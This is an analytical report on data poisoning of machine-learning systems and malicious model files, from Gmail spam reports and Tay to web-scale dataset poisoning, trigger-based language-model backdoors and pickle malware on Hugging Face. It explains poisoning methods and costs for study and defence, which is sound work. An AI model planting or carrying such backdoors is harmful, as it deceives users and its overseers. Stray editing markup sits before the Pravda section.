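Suppose a filter looks for one phrase, "cheap refills", and uses reports from users to estimate the chance that an email containing it is spam:

chance of spam = spam reports / (spam reports + "not spam" reports)

Users have reported 90 emails containing the phrase as spam and 10 as legitimate, so the filter estimates a 90% chance that such an email is spam. It blocks anything above 50%. A spammer then opens 200 accounts, sends each one an email containing the phrase, and reports all 200 emails as "not spam". The estimate falls to 90 out of 300, or 30%, and after the next retraining, emails containing the phrase get through. The spammer can check this by sending another one to their own account.

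Real filters weigh thousands of features, so a single phrase usually has little effect on the result, but the weakness remains if every report counts equally. One remedy is to give reports from new accounts less weight. If each counts for a tenth as much as a report from an established user, the 200 false reports count as 20, the estimate falls only to 75%, and the filter still blocks the phrase. But honest new users also have less influence.

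Researchers had anticipated poisoning by 2008. That year, Nelson, Barreno and colleagues tested SpamBayes, a filter that learns from examples of spam and legitimate mail, and showed that an attacker who controlled 1% of the training messages could make it useless. An attacker could also stop a victim from receiving particular emails. This was a laboratory result, and 1% is a lot of mail for a large provider. If a filter trains on a billion messages, the attacker has to supply 10 million.

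### Attempts on Gmail's filter

Some spammers do work at that sort of scale. Bursztein (2018), who helped protect Gmail at Google, writes in *Attacks against machine learning* that some of the most advanced spammer groups regularly reported huge amounts of spam as "not spam" to shift what the filter classified as legitimate. Google saw at least four large-scale attempts to do this between the end of November 2017 and early 2018.

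Bursztein doesn't say whether any of them changed what the filter let through, so these are observed attempts rather than known successes. Google must have had the data to find out, but it had a reason not to publicize a spammer's success. The groups kept trying, but that isn't much evidence either way, because false reports take little effort once a group has the accounts, and an attack that rarely works might still be worth repeating.

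Gmail also had defences that would have limited the harm from a partly successful attack. It combined several classifiers with a system that tracks senders' reputations, so spammers who skewed one classifier still had to get past the rest. Bursztein recommends limiting how much of the training data any small group of users can supply, and comparing each new version of a filter with the old one on the same traffic. He also recommends keeping a fixed set of test emails that a new version must classify correctly before launch. If that set included an obvious "cheap refills" advertisement, the poisoned filter in the example would fail the test.

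Bursztein also counts false complaints against legitimate content as "data poisoning". One of his examples is from 2017, when a group of 4chan users left thousands of one-star ratings for CNN's app in Google's and Apple's app stores. The group manipulated feedback, but an average star rating can be calculated without a model, and he doesn't describe any model that learned from the ratings. Unless one did, the campaign was closer to vote rigging than to poisoning a model.

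### The altered samples on VirusTotal

Anyone can upload a file to VirusTotal, a malware-analysis service, but the verdicts on it come from dozens of antivirus products, not from the uploader. Security companies also use the uploaded files as malware samples.

According to MITRE, researchers at the security company McAfee noticed an unusual rise in reports of one family of ransomware, malware that locks a victim's files until they pay. Somebody had uploaded many samples of it in a short time. The samples had all been compiled at the same moment, and their code was between 74% and 98% similar. The researchers concluded that somebody had used a tool to rewrite one program into many variants, some of which wouldn't run.

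The *Case Studies Page* of the 2020 *Adversarial ML Threat Matrix* goes further. It reports that several antivirus companies began to classify the files as that ransomware, although most of the files didn't work, and concludes that they had poisoned the data that models use to recognise the family. The new classifications show that the files affected labels. To show that they also affected a model, somebody would have to show that a retrained detector missed real ransomware or flagged harmless programs, and neither account reports such a test. The labels may not even have been wrong, since a broken copy of a ransomware program is still a copy of it.

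MITRE lists the actor as unknown and gives no references for the case. The uploader could have been a criminal trying to confuse detectors, or a researcher curious about how antivirus products handle variants. The case is at most an observed attempt, and it wasn't hostile if the uploader was a researcher.

### Whether Tay learned or repeated

Microsoft launched its chatbot Tay on Twitter on March 23, 2016, for Americans aged 18 to 24. The company suspended the account within 16 hours, after Tay had posted more than 96,000 tweets, according to Wikipedia's *Tay (chatbot)*. Some of the tweets were racist or otherwise abusive, and Microsoft blamed "a coordinated attack by a subset of people", whom MITRE identifies as 4chan users.

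The attack and its effect were public, so Tay is a confirmed incident of people turning a live chatbot abusive. It is less clear whether they did it by poisoning its training data. Tay might just have repeated what people told it to say, in which case it learned nothing. It might have stored their phrases and reused them in later conversations without changing its weights. Or Microsoft's system might have trained Tay on the conversations, which would be data poisoning in the full sense.

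The *Case Studies Page* supports the last explanation. It describes Tay's conversations with users as training data, which the attackers then poisoned. But one of its two sources is Microsoft's apology, which, as PCWorld noted, didn't explain how the attack worked. The apology, which the AI Incident Database reproduces, mentions only a "vulnerability" that remained despite a lot of filtering and extensive user studies before the launch. PCWorld reported a common belief that users had typed "repeat after me", and that Tay repeated the phrase that followed and added it to its vocabulary.

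MITRE reports that after some users got Tay to produce abuse, it produced similar abuse towards others. This suggests that Tay was not only repeating phrases on command and that something carried over between conversations, though a stored list of phrases would explain this as well as retraining would. Some answers also looked scripted. People noticed nearly identical replies about Gamergate, an online harassment campaign, and Gizmodo suspected that Microsoft had hard-wired them. A single tweet, or even a few dozen screenshots from Tay's 96,000 tweets, is therefore weak evidence of what Tay had learned.

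Tay's attackers probably relied on both repetition and some kind of learning. The attack is confirmed, but without Microsoft's logs it counts only as an observed attempt at data poisoning. Tay and the VirusTotal samples are the only poisoning cases among the 18 incidents in MITRE's ATLAS. The Realized label for Training Data Poisoning therefore seems to depend on a chatbot that may have been repeating users' words and on files whose uploader nobody has identified. Gmail's spammers would be a better example because their intent is not in doubt.

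### The ByteDance intern

Someone with access to the training machines can interfere with training directly, without going through user feedback. In October 2024, after rumours spread on Chinese social media, ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, confirmed that an intern had maliciously interfered with model training. The company said the interference had not affected its online services or other commercial projects (TechNode, 2024). It also said that rumours of damage involving more than 8,000 graphics processors (GPUs) and millions of dollars in losses were exaggerated.

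The company had dismissed the intern, Tian Keyu, that August. In November it sued him in Beijing for 8 million yuan ($1.1 million), as Insurance Journal (2024) reported. Tian gave his version on a podcast on October 12, 2026, and former colleagues published a long reply the same day. Their accounts and the company's all differ a great deal.

| Account | Period in 2024 | What Tian did | Whose work suffered |
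|---|---|---|---|
| ByteDance's internal notice | June to July | Wrote and altered code to attack training runs | His team's research project |
| Tian | About five times in about ten days | Used a program to stop or freeze another intern's jobs | That intern's |
| Former colleagues | March to July 30 | Corrupted a model used in training, altered training code and made the faults hard to trace | Two projects, LlamaGen and Goku |

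They also disagree about the motive. iFeng's *被字节开除的实习生、北大博士田柯宇，在世界模型领域创业* (2026) quotes the internal notice, which blames Tian's dissatisfaction with how the team allocated resources. Tian says he was never short of GPUs and acted because the other intern was taking colleagues' computing time and stopping their programs. The former colleagues reply that the first project he attacked used fewer than 100 GPUs, when nobody was competing for them.

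According to the colleagues, the faults were hard to diagnose because they were intermittent. When only a few machines malfunction, the cause could be the hardware, the data, the settings or the code, and the team spent months rerunning jobs to find it. On July 30 somebody happened to notice altered code on one machine. According to the machine's login records, only Tian and its owner had used it. The next day the team found what looked like sabotage code in Tian's directory.

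Huxiu's *AI创业，道德有价值吗？* (2026) reports that five people, including LlamaGen's first author, put their names to this account. That makes it more credible than an anonymous post, but Huxiu's *双面田柯宇* (2026) cautions that it is one side's version and that Tian had not answered its technical claims.

The court ordered Tian to pay 500,000 yuan for breach of contract and rejected the 8 million yuan claim and ByteDance's request for a public apology. ByteDance's appeal was still pending in October 2026, according to iFeng's *被字节开除实习生田柯宇创业估值2亿美元 投毒事件双方说法分歧* (2026). An award for breach of contract is consistent with all three accounts. *字节前实习生田柯宇回应“模型投毒* (Yang, 2026) describes the ruling as finding a breach that fell short of a crime, but the court had no criminal charge to decide because this was a civil case.

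### Data poisoning or ordinary sabotage

Tian admits that he interfered with a colleague's training runs and affected the colleague's experiments, so this is a confirmed case of sabotage. He rejects the word "poisoning". If his account is accurate, he is right, because freezing a program changes neither the training data nor the finished model. The same method would also work on software that doesn't use machine learning, such as a payroll system.

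The colleagues describe something closer to poisoning. LlamaGen learned to generate images from captions, which a separate language model first turned into lists of numbers. The colleagues allege that Tian added random noise to the language model's weights. If he did, LlamaGen would have trained on corrupted lists even though nobody had changed the images or captions.

They also allege that Tian reversed the direction of training for Goku, a video-generation project. Training normally adjusts each weight like this:

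new weight = old weight − step size × slope of the error

Suppose a model has a single weight w and its error is (w − 3)². If w is 1, the error is 4 and its slope is −4. Training subtracts 0.1 times the slope from the weight, which moves the weight to 1.4 and lowers the error to 2.56. If someone changes the subtraction to an addition, the weight moves to 0.6 and the error rises to 5.76. The model then gets worse with every step, even though the training data are sound.

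The forecasts differ in how much of this tampering they cover. Gartner's prediction mentioned only training-data poisoning, which would cover the noise but not the reversed training. OWASP's broader heading since 2025, data and model poisoning, can cover both. So can MITRE's technique Poison AI Model, which includes "otherwise interfering with its training process" and making a model worse in general. MITRE rates that technique only Demonstrated, and ATLAS does not list the ByteDance case among its incidents. If the appeal court or an independent investigator confirmed the colleagues' account, MITRE would have good grounds to raise the rating.

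Even then, the case would differ from what most forecasters feared, which was a model that seems to work, goes into use and then misbehaves. Nobody would release a model that gets worse with every step. The colleagues describe mostly months of wasted work, and ByteDance says its online services were unaffected.

A later Chinese case is better established and has even less to do with machine learning. ITHome's *北京首例“破坏人工智能模型刑事案件”宣判* (2026), relaying a report by Red Star News, calls it Beijing's first criminal case over damage to AI models. An engineer surnamed Wang worked in a company's AI short-drama department, which had moved its files to a new computing cluster and told staff they no longer had permission to use the old one. On September 3, 2024, Wang logged into the old cluster and couldn't find the department's folder. Wang then opened the AI games department's folder and entered a command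 to delete everything in it.

The command ran for more than 17 hours before the company's staff stopped it. It affected about 89 terabytes of data, including models that generate 3D objects from text and the data used to train them, and halted the department's projects. The court sentenced Wang to five years and ten months in prison for damaging a computer information system and ordered compensation of about 204,000 yuan. A higher court dismissed Wang's appeal on June 26, 2026. ITHome gives no motive. The sabotage is a confirmed incident, but Wang didn't alter what any model had learned, and the same command would have worked equally well on files unrelated to machine learning.

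## Poisoning training data gathered from the web

Spammers exploited Gmail's feature for reporting spam. Attackers usually have no such channel for poisoning a large language model or an image generator, but these models are trained largely on web pages and images that anyone can publish.

### How web pages become training data

Most developers of language models start with Common Crawl, a non-profit's archive of the web. According to *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026), it holds over 300 billion pages and grows by 3 to 5 billion a month. It leaves out pages that require a login. Developers extract the text from the archived pages, drop duplicates, and filter out pages that look like spam or are in the wrong language.

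*Getting Your Indices in a Row* (Altemir Mariñas, Sternfeld and colleagues, 2025) describes this process for Apertus, an open Swiss model trained on about 15 trillion tokens. Much of its text came from FineWeb, a filtered version of Common Crawl. The developers also removed sites that had opted out of AI crawling, masked email addresses and bank account numbers, and filtered out toxic text in nine languages. None of these steps checks whether a page is true or why somebody wrote it. The developers added some harmless "poison" themselves so that researchers could study its effects.

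Image datasets often contain web addresses instead of the pictures themselves. LAION-400M, for example, lists about 400 million addresses, with a caption for each picture. Anyone who wants to train on it has to download the pictures from the original sites, perhaps years after LAION made the list.

An outsider can therefore interfere with the training data by publishing their own pages, adding comments to other people's, editing a page just before an archive copies it, or replacing a picture that is already on a list.

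### Expired domains and Wikipedia snapshots

*Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) studied the last two of these. Website owners rent their domain names, and if they stop paying, someone else can take over the name and put a different picture at the same address. The paper examined ten image datasets and found that all of them contained links to expired domains that were for sale. For $60 a year, an attacker could have controlled 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 pictures.

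Some attacks need less than that. The researchers trained an image model on a private copy of LAION-400M in which they had replaced 1,000 pictures, or 0.00025% of the total. The model then misidentified a chosen picture as they intended in 60% of tests. Attacks meant to make a safety filter treat a chosen picture as unsafe worked more than 90% of the time.

To find out whether people still downloaded these datasets, the researchers bought six of the expired domains in each and recorded the requests. Over six months they counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned. They returned a "not found" error each time, so nobody received a poisoned picture. The experiment showed that an attacker could insert poisoned pictures into live datasets, but the effect on a model has been shown only in the laboratory.

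Wikipedia has a different weakness, which is the way it makes the copies that developers train on. It publishes a complete copy twice a month, and the copying program visits articles in a predictable order. Volunteers usually undo vandalism on the live site within minutes, but a bad edit made just before the program reaches an article could stay in that copy permanently. From past edits, Carlini and colleagues estimated that an attacker could have poisoned 6.5% of English articles this way, and a median of 8.2% in other languages. They made no edits, and they expected Wikipedia's limits on rapid editing to prevent an attack on that scale.

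The researchers also looked for signs that someone had already used the expired-domain attack, by searching two datasets for domains that had changed hands and now served different pictures. In the smaller dataset, Conceptual Captions, the only real match was a domain reseller who answered every request with an advertisement. The researchers found no malicious domain in LAION-400M. This is better evidence than a lack of reports, because they knew what an attack would look like and searched for it, but it covers only two datasets and one kind of attack.

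Six of the ten datasets now come with a hash of each picture, a digital fingerprint that changes if the file changes. The researchers also added an option to the most popular download program to reject pictures that don't match. This check can discard much of a dataset. Of the 3.3 million pictures in Conceptual Captions, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. Many of those that didn't match had probably just been resized or saved in a new format. Three large datasets released after the paper first appeared had no hashes. The researchers also told Wikipedia about its weakness and suggested copying articles in random order, but they don't report that it made the change.

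### Comments on other people's pages

An attacker who doesn't want to buy a domain can post comments. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated the chance that an attempt to comment on a random page would put the comment in a training set:

chance of inclusion = 0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 = 0.0013

They detected comments on 3.4% of the pages they sampled from Common Crawl. When they replaced real comments with their own text, 71.9% of it survived text extraction. Of the pages where it survived, 5.5% passed the filters used for Dolma 3, an open training set. To get 250 poisoned pages into the data, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages, which is feasible with automated posting.

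The researchers did all this on saved copies of pages, to avoid spamming real sites. Their estimate therefore doesn't account for moderators and spam filters, which could make the real chance much lower. They also found that advertisements are a poor way to poison the data, because Common Crawl saves a page before the adverts load.

### The 250-document result

Researchers used to express the amount of poison an attacker needs as a percentage of the training data, often 0.1%. This made large models look fairly safe, because 0.1% of a huge dataset is a lot of text. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) found that an attack's success depended much more on the number of poisoned documents than on their percentage of the training data.

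Researchers trained 72 language models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion weights, and put 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then gibberish. The attack failed with 100 documents, but with 250, models of every size learned to produce gibberish after the trigger and wrote normally without it.

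The documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them came to 420,000 tokens. The largest model trained on 260 billion tokens, which makes the poisoned share:

420,000 / 260,000,000,000 = 0.00016%

Poisoned text made up 0.0035% of the training data for the smallest model, which was trained on 12 billion tokens. The largest model saw over 20 times as much clean text, and the attack worked about as well. Souly and colleagues point out that larger models need fewer examples to learn something, which may offset the dilution. The trigger's rarity probably also helped, because the model learned no other response to it from the clean text.

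Producing gibberish is more of a nuisance than a danger. The researchers chose this behaviour because they could measure it without further training. They didn't test whether the behaviour would survive the later training that turns a raw language model into a chatbot, or whether a more complicated behaviour would take more documents. In a separate experiment, a trigger made a model switch from English to German, and further training on clean text slowly weakened the effect.

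The result also doesn't show what would happen in the largest models. Apertus trained on nearly 60 times as much text as the biggest model in the experiment, so 250 documents would make up about 0.000003% of its training data. That may well be enough to poison it, but nobody has published a study that tested this on a leading company's model.

### What later training removes

Two papers from 2026 tested whether poison survives later training, and they got different results. In one, Graf and colleagues planted opinions, such as that Citroën makes better cars than Renault. Their largest model, which had 1.3 billion weights and was trained on data with 0.1% of its tokens poisoned, favoured the attacker's choice 71.5% of the time, compared with 52.5% for a clean model. After further training on clean conversations, the figures were 54.0% and 51.3%, so most of the effect had gone, though smaller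 models kept more of it.

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, planted a more dangerous backdoor in models trained to operate a computer by writing commands. They poisoned only the web text used in the first stage of training. A trigger was supposed to make the model write a command that would download and run an attacker's program. The backdoor survived three later stages of clean training and worked better in larger models. With a trigger that could turn up in ordinary work, the 4-billion-weight model wrote the command at least once in 32 tries on 92.7% of test prompts, compared with 13.1% for the 0.6-billion-weight model. A rarer and stranger trigger worked on only 10.5% of prompts in the largest model.

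The two results may differ because clean conversations can correct a general opinion but never include the trigger, so they don't train the model to change its response to the trigger. The amount of poison also matters. Most of Hu and colleagues' experiments poisoned 0.1% of 100 billion tokens, about 240 times the 420,000 tokens that Souly and colleagues used. The attack still had some success at 0.0005%, or about 500,000 tokens.

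Some developers use a language model to rewrite web text before training on it, which may remove some poison even if they aren't looking for it. In Graf and colleagues' tests, rewriting removed gibberish poison but preserved about two-thirds of the planted claims. Plausible false articles might therefore survive rewriting, while the gibberish used in the best-known laboratory attack would not.

### Learned in training or found by search

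Many chatbots now search the web before they answer. The system copies text from the search results into the prompt, and the model writes its answer from that text. If one of those pages is false, the answer may be false too, but the model's weights haven't changed.

Poisoned search results can affect an answer as soon as the search engine finds the page, while poisoned training data has no effect until someone trains a new model. Search results are also much easier to fix, because the company can block the site. Removing something from a model's weights may require expensive retraining. Several checks can help to tell the two apart:

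| Check | If the chatbot found the claim by search | If the model learned it in training |
|---|---|---|
| Ask again with search turned off | The claim usually disappears | The claim usually remains |
| Compare the claim's date with the end of the training data | The claim may be newer | The claim must be older |
| Block the site from the search results | The answer can change at once | The answer usually stays the same |
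| Give a downloadable model the start of the article | It usually can't continue the text | It may reproduce the rest |

None of these checks is conclusive. A model with search turned off may repeat a false claim because the question implied it was true, or because it learned the claim from an article debunking it. A link to a planted page shows that the chatbot searched, but the model could also have learned the claim in training.

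### What the Pravda network has published

` text's source title, if any, and the title is unchanged.
</guideline_check>

<rewritten>
The Pravda network is a group of about 150 websites that republish claims from pro-Kremlin sources. In *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global 'News' Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools*, Sadeghi and Blachez (2025) of NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, put its output at 3.6 million articles in 2024, or almost 10,000 a day. The network certainly published the material.

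The network's purpose is less certain. Researchers infer that it targets chatbots because it publishes far more than its few human readers could want. NewsGuard also quotes John Mark Dougan, an American propagandist based in Moscow, who told Russian officials that spreading Russian narratives could "change worldwide AI". His remark shows that somebody in Moscow had the idea, but not that the network's operators were acting on it.

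According to the AI Incident Database, NewsGuard tested ten chatbots on 15 false claims that the network had spread, and the chatbots repeated the claims 33% of the time. NewsGuard wrote that the network was infiltrating chatbots' "retrieved data", which suggests that the chatbots found the claims through search rather than learning them in training. Many people still took the result as proof that Russia had poisoned the models' training data, and Meduza (2025) quoted NewsGuard's phrase under a headline about training data.

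Other evidence suggests that the chatbots found this material through search. The Decoder reported that Microsoft's Copilot stopped quoting Pravda sites directly in March 2025 and then began citing the network's posts on VK, a Russian social network. It looks as though the sites were blocked and the search engine found the next best source. Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) reported that the rate of false answers in NewsGuard's tests had doubled in a year. During that year, companies had given their chatbots web access and made them less likely to decline to answer.

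Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, dispute NewsGuard's reading. They put 13 prompts to four chatbots, repeated them in Britain and Switzerland, and collected 416 answers. Only 5% of the answers supported a false claim, and 8% cited a Pravda site. Four answers used a Pravda link to support a false claim. Almost all the citations came in response to very specific questions on subjects that reliable outlets hadn't covered. The researchers call these gaps "data voids" and argue that chatbots cite Pravda because they can find little else. They also criticise NewsGuard for not publishing its full set of prompts and for counting some answers that had flagged a claim as disinformation.

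Their criticism of the 33% figure is persuasive, but their own 13 prompts are too few to produce a reliable rate. Their explanation is also compatible with a deliberate campaign, because someone who invents an obscure story and publishes it on 150 sites supplies all the search results for a subject that no reliable outlet has covered. Many of the chatbots could search the web, so neither audit shows what the models had learned in training.

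### Whether Pravda articles reached a model's weights

*Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), by the Atlantic Council's research group DFRLab, provides better evidence about training data. It found only 37 pages from the English-language Pravda site in Common Crawl in November 2024, but about 40,000 a year later. The articles had therefore reached the archive that many developers start from, but each developer filters it differently. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) reports that the developers of TildeOpen, a European language model, removed the network's domains from their data.

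In *The Digital Poisoners*, Brandizzi searched Nemotron, a filtered NVIDIA dataset, for 306 domains linked to the network and found about 29,000 documents. The list of domains may be too broad for this to be good evidence that Pravda articles reached a finished training set. Brandizzi's matches in Common Crawl go back to 2013, long before the network's recent expansion, and two-thirds are in Ukrainian or Slovak. Ukraine and Slovakia both have established newspapers with "Pravda" in their names, so some of the matches may be ordinary journalism. Brandizzi classed only 2.68% of the Common Crawl matches as hardcore propaganda.

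DFRLab couldn't test whether the articles had changed a model. It needed a large model that hadn't been further trained as a chatbot. The best one available, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, was trained on text only up to December 2023, before most Pravda articles were published.

DFRLab tested Llama on a January 2023 article by RT, a Russian state broadcaster, that made false claims about American biological laboratories in Ukraine. Llama reproduced the article almost word for word when given its opening sentence. Common Crawl had archived the article at least 17 times. RT's text was therefore almost certainly in Llama's training data, but a model can memorise an article without repeating its claims when somebody asks about the subject. DFRLab could not get Llama to reproduce text from Reliable Russian News, part of another Russian campaign, although Common Crawl held nearly 10,000 of its pages. A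 failed extraction like this is only weak evidence that Meta filtered those pages out.

DFRLab says the Pravda pages in Common Crawl will "almost certainly" skew future models, and cites the 250-document result to show how little poison is needed. But that result doesn't transfer well to propaganda. The 250 documents taught a model how to respond to a phrase that almost never appeared in clean text, whereas an article about Ukraine is mixed in with a vast amount of other writing on the same war. The opinions that Graf and colleagues planted are a closer comparison, and later training removed most of their effect.

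If the Pravda network was aiming at models, it is an observed attempt at poisoning training data. Its effect on search results is better established, since chatbots have publicly cited its pages in support of false claims. None of the 18 incidents in ATLAS is a case of poisoned web data.

### State media in training data

The best evidence that political text on the web has changed models comes from ordinary state media. In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) searched CulturaX, an open training set derived from Common Crawl, for text from Chinese state-scripted articles and a state-backed news app. They found matching passages in 3.1 million documents, or 1.64% of the Chinese-language portion. The share was as high as 24% among documents that mentioned political leaders and institutions. Only 12% of the matching documents came from known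 government or news sites, so blocking those sites would miss most of them.

They then gave commercial models the first ten words of distinctive phrases from state media, and the models produced the next ten words correctly 3% to almost 10% of the time. The phrases were probably in the training data, since the models did at least as well on them as on common phrases from the Chinese web.

The researchers trained an open model, Llama 2 13B, on additional Chinese text to measure the effect on its answers. After the model was trained on only 6,400 state-scripted articles, its answers to questions in Chinese were more favourable to the Chinese government than the original model's almost 80% of the time. Other Chinese text had a similar but weaker effect, so the language alone did not account for the full effect of the scripted articles. In a separate test, GPT-3.5's answers were more favourable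 to China when the questions were in Chinese than when they were in English.

Articles written by the Chinese government were in a training set, and similar material changed a model in the laboratory. The evidence about commercial models is less direct, because Chinese-language text could make them more favourable to China for other reasons. Waight and colleagues believe the influence has so far been unintentional. The government wrote the articles to persuade people, and developers happened to collect them. Data poisoning requires an intention to change a model, so this case doesn't qualify, although it shows how a deliberate campaign might work.

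Such a campaign would also compete with the many state media articles already in web data. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) draws on FineWeb and its multilingual counterpart for a collection of 118 million state media articles.

### Pictures altered by artists

Some artists poison their own work to discourage developers from using it. Nightshade, a tool that researchers at the University of Chicago released in January 2024, makes faint changes to a picture that can mislead a model trained on it. For example, it can alter pictures of dogs so that a model learns features of cats from them. A model trained on enough of these pictures starts to draw cats when someone asks for a dog. In the researchers' laboratory tests, fewer than 100 altered pictures could corrupt a model's response to one prompt.

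Artists have published altered pictures, but it is much harder to show that any reached a training set. LAION compiled its best-known lists before Nightshade existed, so an altered picture could enter those datasets only if an artist put it at an address already on a list. Checking the hashes that protect against expired domains would also exclude the artist's replacement. Newer datasets could contain Nightshade pictures, but companies rarely disclose which pictures they use.

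To show that poisoning affected a released image generator, someone would have to find altered pictures in its training data and compare the generator with a version trained without them. No such comparison appears to be public. A poor picture of a dog is not enough evidence, because image generators also make many mistakes when nobody has tampered with their training data.

### Content written for chatbots in 2026

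Anti-AI activists have also organised to spread false information. A Reddit group called r/poison gained 46,000 followers between January and August 2026, according to AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026). AdNews reports that such groups once caused DuckDuckGo's AI search summary to include the false claim that Donald Trump had died of rabies. If so, they changed a live product's answer, but this doesn't show that anyone had trained a model on the story, because the system writes search summaries from pages it has just found.

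*Чат-ботам готовят «нужную» картину мира* (2026), a report from the Russian technology news site SecurityLab, says Israel is funding material designed for AI systems to read, index and cite. That description fits an attempt to influence search results at least as well as one to influence training, and it doesn't show that any chatbot changed its answers.

Demos, a British think tank, analysed 3,000 answers from five models in a study of the Foundation to Battle Injustice, a Russian organisation under EU sanctions. About one in six answers supported or amplified the organisation's claims, while 52% explicitly refuted them, according to InternetUA's *Дослідження: ШІ відтворює російські фейки* (2026). Demos also warned of "RAG poisoning", in which chatbots search the web and find false material on credible-looking sites. RAG stands for retrieval-augmented generation, which means answering from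 retrieved documents.

A NATO-accredited research centre in Latvia studied the problem during the country's 2026 parliamentary election. *LLM grooming, measured* (Bergmanis-Korāts, Tampere and Fillies, 2026) analysed 18,263 answers from four AI search assistants. The assistants cited sources owned or influenced by hostile states in 34.6% of answers in Russian, compared with 9.8% in English and 4.0% in Latvian. The share didn't rise before the election, though it might have if somebody had been flooding the web to influence voters. The researchers attribute the differences between languages mainly to how the assistants find and choose sources.

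Chatbots may still do better than ordinary search engines. In NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), chatbots failed less often than search engines to challenge a false narrative. A search engine was counted as failing if all the relevant links on its first page of results gave false information.

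## Harmful code in downloadable model files

An attacker can reach victims much sooner by publishing a model than by poisoning web pages, which have no effect until a developer trains on them. Anyone can open an account on Hugging Face, the largest site for sharing AI models, and some kinds of model file can run a program on the computer of whoever loads them.

### Why loading a model can run code

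A model file holds many numbers and a description of how they fit together. Many developers save these files with pickle, which can store almost any Python object. It saves an object as instructions for rebuilding it, such as "make a list", "put these numbers in it" and "call this function". The function is supposed to help rebuild the model, but the file's author can choose one that starts another program instead.

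Python follows these instructions one by one as it reads the file. ReversingLabs tested this with a harmless file it had deliberately damaged near the end. Loading the file produced an error, but only after its code had run and written a new file to the disk. Malicious code may therefore have already run by the time someone deletes a model that won't load.

The code can do whatever the person loading the file can do. On a laptop, it can usually read documents and saved passwords. On a company's server, it may find the keys to databases and cloud accounts. It can also install a program that keeps running after the user deletes the model.

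*Models Are Codes* (Zhao, Hou and colleagues, 2024) sorts 15 common model file formats by their risk of running harmful code. Files in Pickle and four similar Python formats can run any code their creator puts in them. Files in four TensorFlow and Keras formats can run some code, though with more obstacles. The other six formats had no known way to run code.

One of those six is safetensors, which Hugging Face developed for the purpose. A safetensors file starts with a list of number tables, giving each table's name, dimensions and position, followed by the numbers themselves. A table of 1,000 by 1,000 weights at four bytes each takes up exactly 4 million bytes. *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026) reports that the loader rejects any file that the listed tables don't fill exactly. Someone could still disguise a program as weights, but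 the loader wouldn't run it.

Storing a model's weights in a safe format doesn't protect users from code that comes with them. Models with unusual designs often need their own Python files, which the loading software can run if the user gives permission. *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting* (Siddiq, Romel and colleagues, 2026) treats this permission as a critical security concern on several sharing sites, including Hugging Face. In June 2026 the security company Pluto Security disclosed a flaw that let a model's configuration file run code even when the user had refused permission (SiliconANGLE, *Critical Hugging Face Transformers flaw ran attacker code on a routine model*, 2026).

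Pickle is now less dangerous for people who keep their software up to date. Since version 2.6, the PyTorch toolkit has loaded only weights by default, which blocks harmful pickle files, according to ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026).

### Early finds that looked like tests

*Data Scientists Targeted by Malicious Hugging Face ML Models with Silent Backdoor*, published by the security company JFrog in February 2024, reports about 100 models on Hugging Face with "real, harmful payloads", but attributes most of the "malicious" code on the site to researchers and bug hunters. One file only opened the computer's calculator. Ars Technica's *Hugging Face, the GitHub of AI, hosted code that backdoored user devices* (2024) reports that JFrog told reporters 10 of its finds were "truly malicious".

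JFrog looked most closely at a model from a user called baller423. Loading it opened a reverse shell, a connection that lets someone at another computer run commands on the victim's computer. The connection led to a South Korean research network, and a near-copy of the model carried a warning not to download it. JFrog thought these signs meant researchers might be responsible, but said that researchers shouldn't publish working attack code that connects to a real server.

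Users reported another model in the series as dangerous. JFrog concluded that these users were victims, though they may have inspected the file without loading it. JFrog then let the code connect from a decoy computer containing fake secrets. The connection lasted a day, and nobody sent a command.

In February 2025, ReversingLabs reported finding two more models with reverse shells. The company thought they looked like a test of a new method. PyTorch's standard loading function couldn't open either model, so few people are likely to have run the code by accident. Hugging Face removed both within 24 hours of hearing about them. Help Net Security's *Malicious ML models found on Hugging Face Hub* reports that they had been online for more than eight months by then, and that one of them, ballr7, had a name like those of the models JFrog had found. Neither report identifies a victim.

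The files described in Rapid7's *From .pth to p0wned* are harder to explain as tests. Rapid7, another security company, found that several pickle files on one account downloaded and ran a remote-access trojan, a program that gives an outsider lasting control of a computer. The trojan came from a toolkit made for legitimate security testers, so its use doesn't prove a crime, but a tester would have little need to hide the controlling server behind a tunnelling service, as the operator did. Two of the files were only 495 bytes long, far too small to hold a useful model. Rapid7 names no victim, so this is an observed attempt.

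JFrog also found a cryptominer, a program that uses somebody else's computer to earn cryptocurrency, in a fake DeepSeek-R2, the expected successor to the popular R1. Peles points out in *Malicious DeepSeek‑R2 PyTorch Model Discovered Hosting XMRig Miner* that DeepSeek publishes its real models as safetensors files, while the fake was in PyTorch's format. No victim is publicly known.

### Thieves and miners in 2026

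*Reverse Shell Malware Disguised as Qwen2 Model on Hugging Face* (halaali198, 2026), a March report by a pseudonymous researcher, describes a 10-kilobyte pickle file disguised as one of Alibaba's Qwen models. The file contained a reverse shell and no model weights. Hugging Face had counted 108 downloads in three days, but that doesn't show that anyone loaded the file.

Download counts can be very misleading. On May 7 the security company HiddenLayer found a fake version of OpenAI's Privacy Filter at the top of Hugging Face's list of trending models, with about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours. HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) concludes that these numbers were almost certainly inflated. Of the 667 accounts that liked the model, 657 had names in one of two machine-made patterns, such as a first name, a surname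 and three digits.

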